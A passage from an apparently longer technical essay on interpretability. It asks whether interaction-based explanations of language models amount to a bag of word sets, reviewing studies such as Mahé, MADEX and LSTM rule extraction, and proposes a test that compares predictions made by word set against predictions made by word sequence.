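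### Why a set is not yet a phrase

*Cross-LLM Consistency in Inference* compares interactions across language models instead of across texts. Siyu Lou and colleagues describe each interaction as a phrase pattern. In their example, {strong, spatial} adds 0.87 to a model's score for "variation" as the next word. They count an interaction as shared if it appears in both models on the same prompt with the same sign.

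Among the more advanced models, shared interactions accounted for 61% to 77% of the score on financial texts. This percentage compares net totals, so if a model's shared effects added up to 1 and its only other effects were +5 and −5, it would be 100%, even though most of the activity was not shared. Lou and colleagues report that the unshared effects did largely cancel, and that each prediction had 58 to 78 of them, compared with 2 to 22 shared ones.

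Agreement between the models does not show that they treat {strong, spatial} as a phrase, because both received the same prompt with its words in the same order. Suppose one model responds to "strong" only when "spatial" comes next, and the other responds whenever both words occur. Both would share the interaction on any prompt that contains "strong spatial", but only the first would have learned a phrase. The words in a set may also be far apart in the prompt, since Lou and colleagues randomly selected ten meaningful words from each prompt as input variables.

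Before calling the set a phrase, an analyst would need to find a similar effect in other texts that contain "strong spatial" and a different effect when the words are reversed or separated.

### Matching words in sequence

Two older methods come closer to this, although neither computes AND and OR interactions. *Can I Trust You More?* (Tsang, Sun and colleagues, 2018) introduced Mahé, which trains small neural networks to imitate a model's outputs on altered versions of one input and then extracts interactions from those networks. For text, Mahé matches interactions that have the same words in the same order, regardless of how many other words come between them. The pair (not, bad) in "this is not bad" therefore matches the pair in "this does not seem that bad", but it doesn't match a pair in which "bad" comes first.

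The researchers applied Mahé to an LSTM trained to classify film reviews. These are some of the pairs with consistent signs:

| Pair | Sign of the effect | Average number of words between | Sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| "not" before "good" | Negative in 96.7% | 1.4 | 213 |
| "not" before "miss" | Positive in 97.7% | 0.66 | 133 |
| "falls" before "flat" | Negative in 97.6% | 0.17 | 169 |
| "bad" before "worst" | Positive in 95.5% | 5.5 | 44 |

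The positive interaction between "bad" and "worst" is probably a correction for double counting, like the one between "boring" and "disappointing". *High Dimensional Model Explanations* (2020) reports something similar in a BERT classifier, where "stopped" and "mediocre" both count heavily against a review but interact positively. An interaction can therefore have the same sign across contexts even if the words don't form a phrase, and "bad" and "worst" would presumably have the same effect in either order.

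The percentages cover only sentences in which Mahé detected the interaction, and the researchers listed these pairs because their signs were consistent. In a more demanding check, they retrained the LSTM to reverse the effect of a pair in a single sentence. The sign reversed in almost all of the other sentences they checked with the same pair, while accuracy fell by only 1.5% on average. A coincidence of signs would not produce this result, so the network probably handles the pair in much the same way across contexts.

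The same check worked on a transformer that translates English into French. The researchers studied word pairs such as (this, event), which lead to "cet", the form of "this" that French uses before a masculine noun starting with a vowel sound. After they edited the model on one sentence, the pair's effect on "cet" turned negative in nearly all the other sentences.

For images, they could match interactions only at fixed positions. They took a group of image regions, pasted it onto 40 random backgrounds and checked whether the sign stayed the same. This tests the effect of the background, but not the effect of how the regions are arranged.

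In *Feature Interaction Interpretability*, Tsang, Cheng and colleagues (2020) applied a related method, MADEX, to the same kind of film-review classifier. They state that (not, good) and (good, not) are different interactions and that the words' exact positions don't matter. For each pair, they collected 40 sentences that contained the two words in the right order and counted how often MADEX detected an interaction. MADEX detected one in 36 sentences for (never, fails), 27 for (not, good) and 25 for (not, bad).

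In 15 of the 40 sentences with "not" before "bad", MADEX did not identify the pair as interacting. It may have missed some weak interactions, but the two words may also have had little to do with each other, as in "not long, but bad". Apparently, this word order does not guarantee an interaction.

More importantly for the bag-of-words question, both studies assume that word order matters and don't seem to test it. They report no results for sentences with "good" before "not". If those sentences had shown the same negative effect as sentences with "not" before "good", matching by order would have split one interaction into two for no reason. Mahé's editing check could settle this for the LSTM. An analyst could reverse the effect of "not" before "good" in one sentence, then see whether the effect of "good" before "not" also changed.

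### What stable effects imply

Researchers offer stability as evidence that interactions are real patterns in the network. But if they match by word set, the strongest possible result of this kind would turn the combined explanation into a bag of word sets. Let $w_S$ be the average effect of word set $S$ over many texts. The combined explanation predicts the score of a text $x$ as

$$\hat{v}(x) = v_\emptyset + \sum_S n_S(x)\, w_S$$

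where $v_\emptyset$ is the score of the fully masked text and $n_S(x)$ is the number of times the words of $S$ occur together in $x$, in any order. The more stable the effects, the better this formula fits. If they are perfectly stable in every word order, it fits exactly, and the weights are both fixed and independent of position, which are the two parts of the bag-of-words charge that depend on the network.

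For an order-blind network, that would be an accurate description, awkward only for someone who wanted to call the sets phrases.

The effects can also be stable within each word sequence but differ between sequences. The combined explanation is then a table that gives each word sequence a fixed weight, like an n-gram model except that the sequences can have gaps. Because the weights belong to sequences, the explanation depends on word order. A researcher who wants to defend interactions as both real and sensitive to order should therefore look for this pattern rather than for stability in general.

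The two outcomes are hard to distinguish in ordinary text because many words nearly always appear in the same order. Suppose "not" comes before "bad" in 95% of the texts that contain both, and the effect is 2 in those texts and 0 in the other 5%. The average effect for the word set is then 1.9. This is off by 0.1 in most texts, and the mean error is 0.19, so the effect looks very stable. But in the texts where "bad" comes first, the average is off by 1.9.

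Hill and colleagues offer a compromise for single items in a sequence. Their method computes an item's importance at every position, with the other items shuffled, and summarises the results in two numbers: the average over all positions, and how the output changes as the item moves away from its average position. The second number preserves some of the information about position that the average discards. But it would not show that a word matters only in the middle of a text, because the rise before the middle and the fall after it would cancel.

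### Predicting new texts from combined effects

A more decisive check is to predict the network's scores on new texts from the combined effects, once using word order and once ignoring it, and compare the errors. No published study seems to have done this with AND and OR interactions.

Murdoch and Szlam (2017), in *Automatic Rule Extraction from Long Short Term Memory Networks*, ran a forerunner. They measured how much each word contributed to an LSTM's verdict, and averaged the contribution of each phrase of one to five adjacent words over all its occurrences. A simple program then gave each new review the verdict of the highest-ranked phrase it contained. Accuracy was:

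| Classifier | Film reviews | Yelp reviews |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 87.3% | 95.3% |
| Best set of phrase rules | 77.4% | 86.5% |
| Naive Bayes on word counts | 82.6% | Not reported |

On film reviews, naive Bayes, which counts words, worked better than a program that matches phrases. But the program used only one phrase per review, while naive Bayes added up evidence from all the words and learned its weights from the correct labels, so the result doesn't show that word order is useless. Some of the program's errors happened because it didn't use the context around the phrase. For example, it matched "is a great" in a review that called the film's premise a great subject but said Hollywood had squandered it.

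In the 2020 study that introduced MADEX, Tsang and colleagues ran another test on new data, this time about clicks on advertisements. They found which features interacted most often in one model and gave those combinations to other models as extra inputs. Most of the other models became slightly more accurate on a large public data set. However, the features were named fields with no order, such as the hour and the device, and the other models learned their own weights for each combination.

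For the bag-of-words question, the two predictions should use the same effects and differ only in how the analyst matches them:

1. Write short texts of equal length from a small vocabulary, and set some of them aside. Include both sequences of as many pairs of words as possible.
2. Compute the AND effects of all sets of up to three words in the remaining texts, with every word as an input variable.
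3. Average the effects by word set, and separately by word sequence.
4. For each text set aside, add up the matching averages and the score of the fully masked text.
5. Compare both predictions with the network's own score, not with the correct label.

Using AND effects alone avoids the unstable split between AND and OR effects that Chen, Lou and colleagues found. With that split, an interaction might fail to match across texts only because it was fitted as AND in one and OR in another.

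For the toy network, the average errors are easy to work out. Suppose the six orders of "good", "not" and "bad" are equally common in both groups of texts. The last column shows what happens if the new texts also have three neutral words at the front:

| Matching | Average error, same positions | Average error, three words added in front |
|---|---|---|
| Word set | 1.33 | 1.33 |
| Word sequence | 0.89 | 0.89 |
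| Exact position | 0 | 1.33 |
| Word sequence and distance | 0 | 0 |

Word sets predict a score of 0 for every order. Adding word order removes a third of the error, and adding the distance between the words removes the rest. Exact positions predict perfectly when the analyst has seen the words in those positions before, but are no better than word sets when the positions are new.

If two texts contain the same words, predictions based on word sets are the same for both. When the network scores the texts $a$ and $b$, the average absolute error for the pair is therefore at least $|a-b|/2$, no matter how much data is used.

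The amount of data matters for word sequences because each average rests on fewer examples than the average for a word set. A vocabulary of 20 words forms 1,140 sets of three but 6,840 sequences of three. If 1,000 texts each contain eight of those words, chosen and arranged at random, each set of three occurs about 49 times and each sequence about eight times. The counts will be less even in grammatical texts. Computing the effects takes 93 masked inputs per text, or 93,000 in all. When a sequence is too rare to give a reliable average, the analyst can use the average for its word set instead.

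Two further comparisons help interpret the errors. The analyst can randomly reassign the sequence labels among the occurrences of each set and repeat the prediction. This splits the data just as finely but removes the information about order, so the real labels should predict better than the random ones if order matters. The analyst should also predict each new text from its own effects for sets of up to three words. Any error in that prediction comes from leaving out larger sets, not from combining texts.

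If word sets predict as well as word sequences on texts that include both orders, and both errors are small, a bag of word sets is an adequate summary of the network on texts like these. If sequences predict clearly better, the summary should include word order. If both errors are large even though the texts' own effects predict well, the summary should next add the distance between words, because in this design an effect can depend only on its words and their positions. In longer prompts with a visible background, large errors could also come from the surrounding text, as the changes between question templates suggest.
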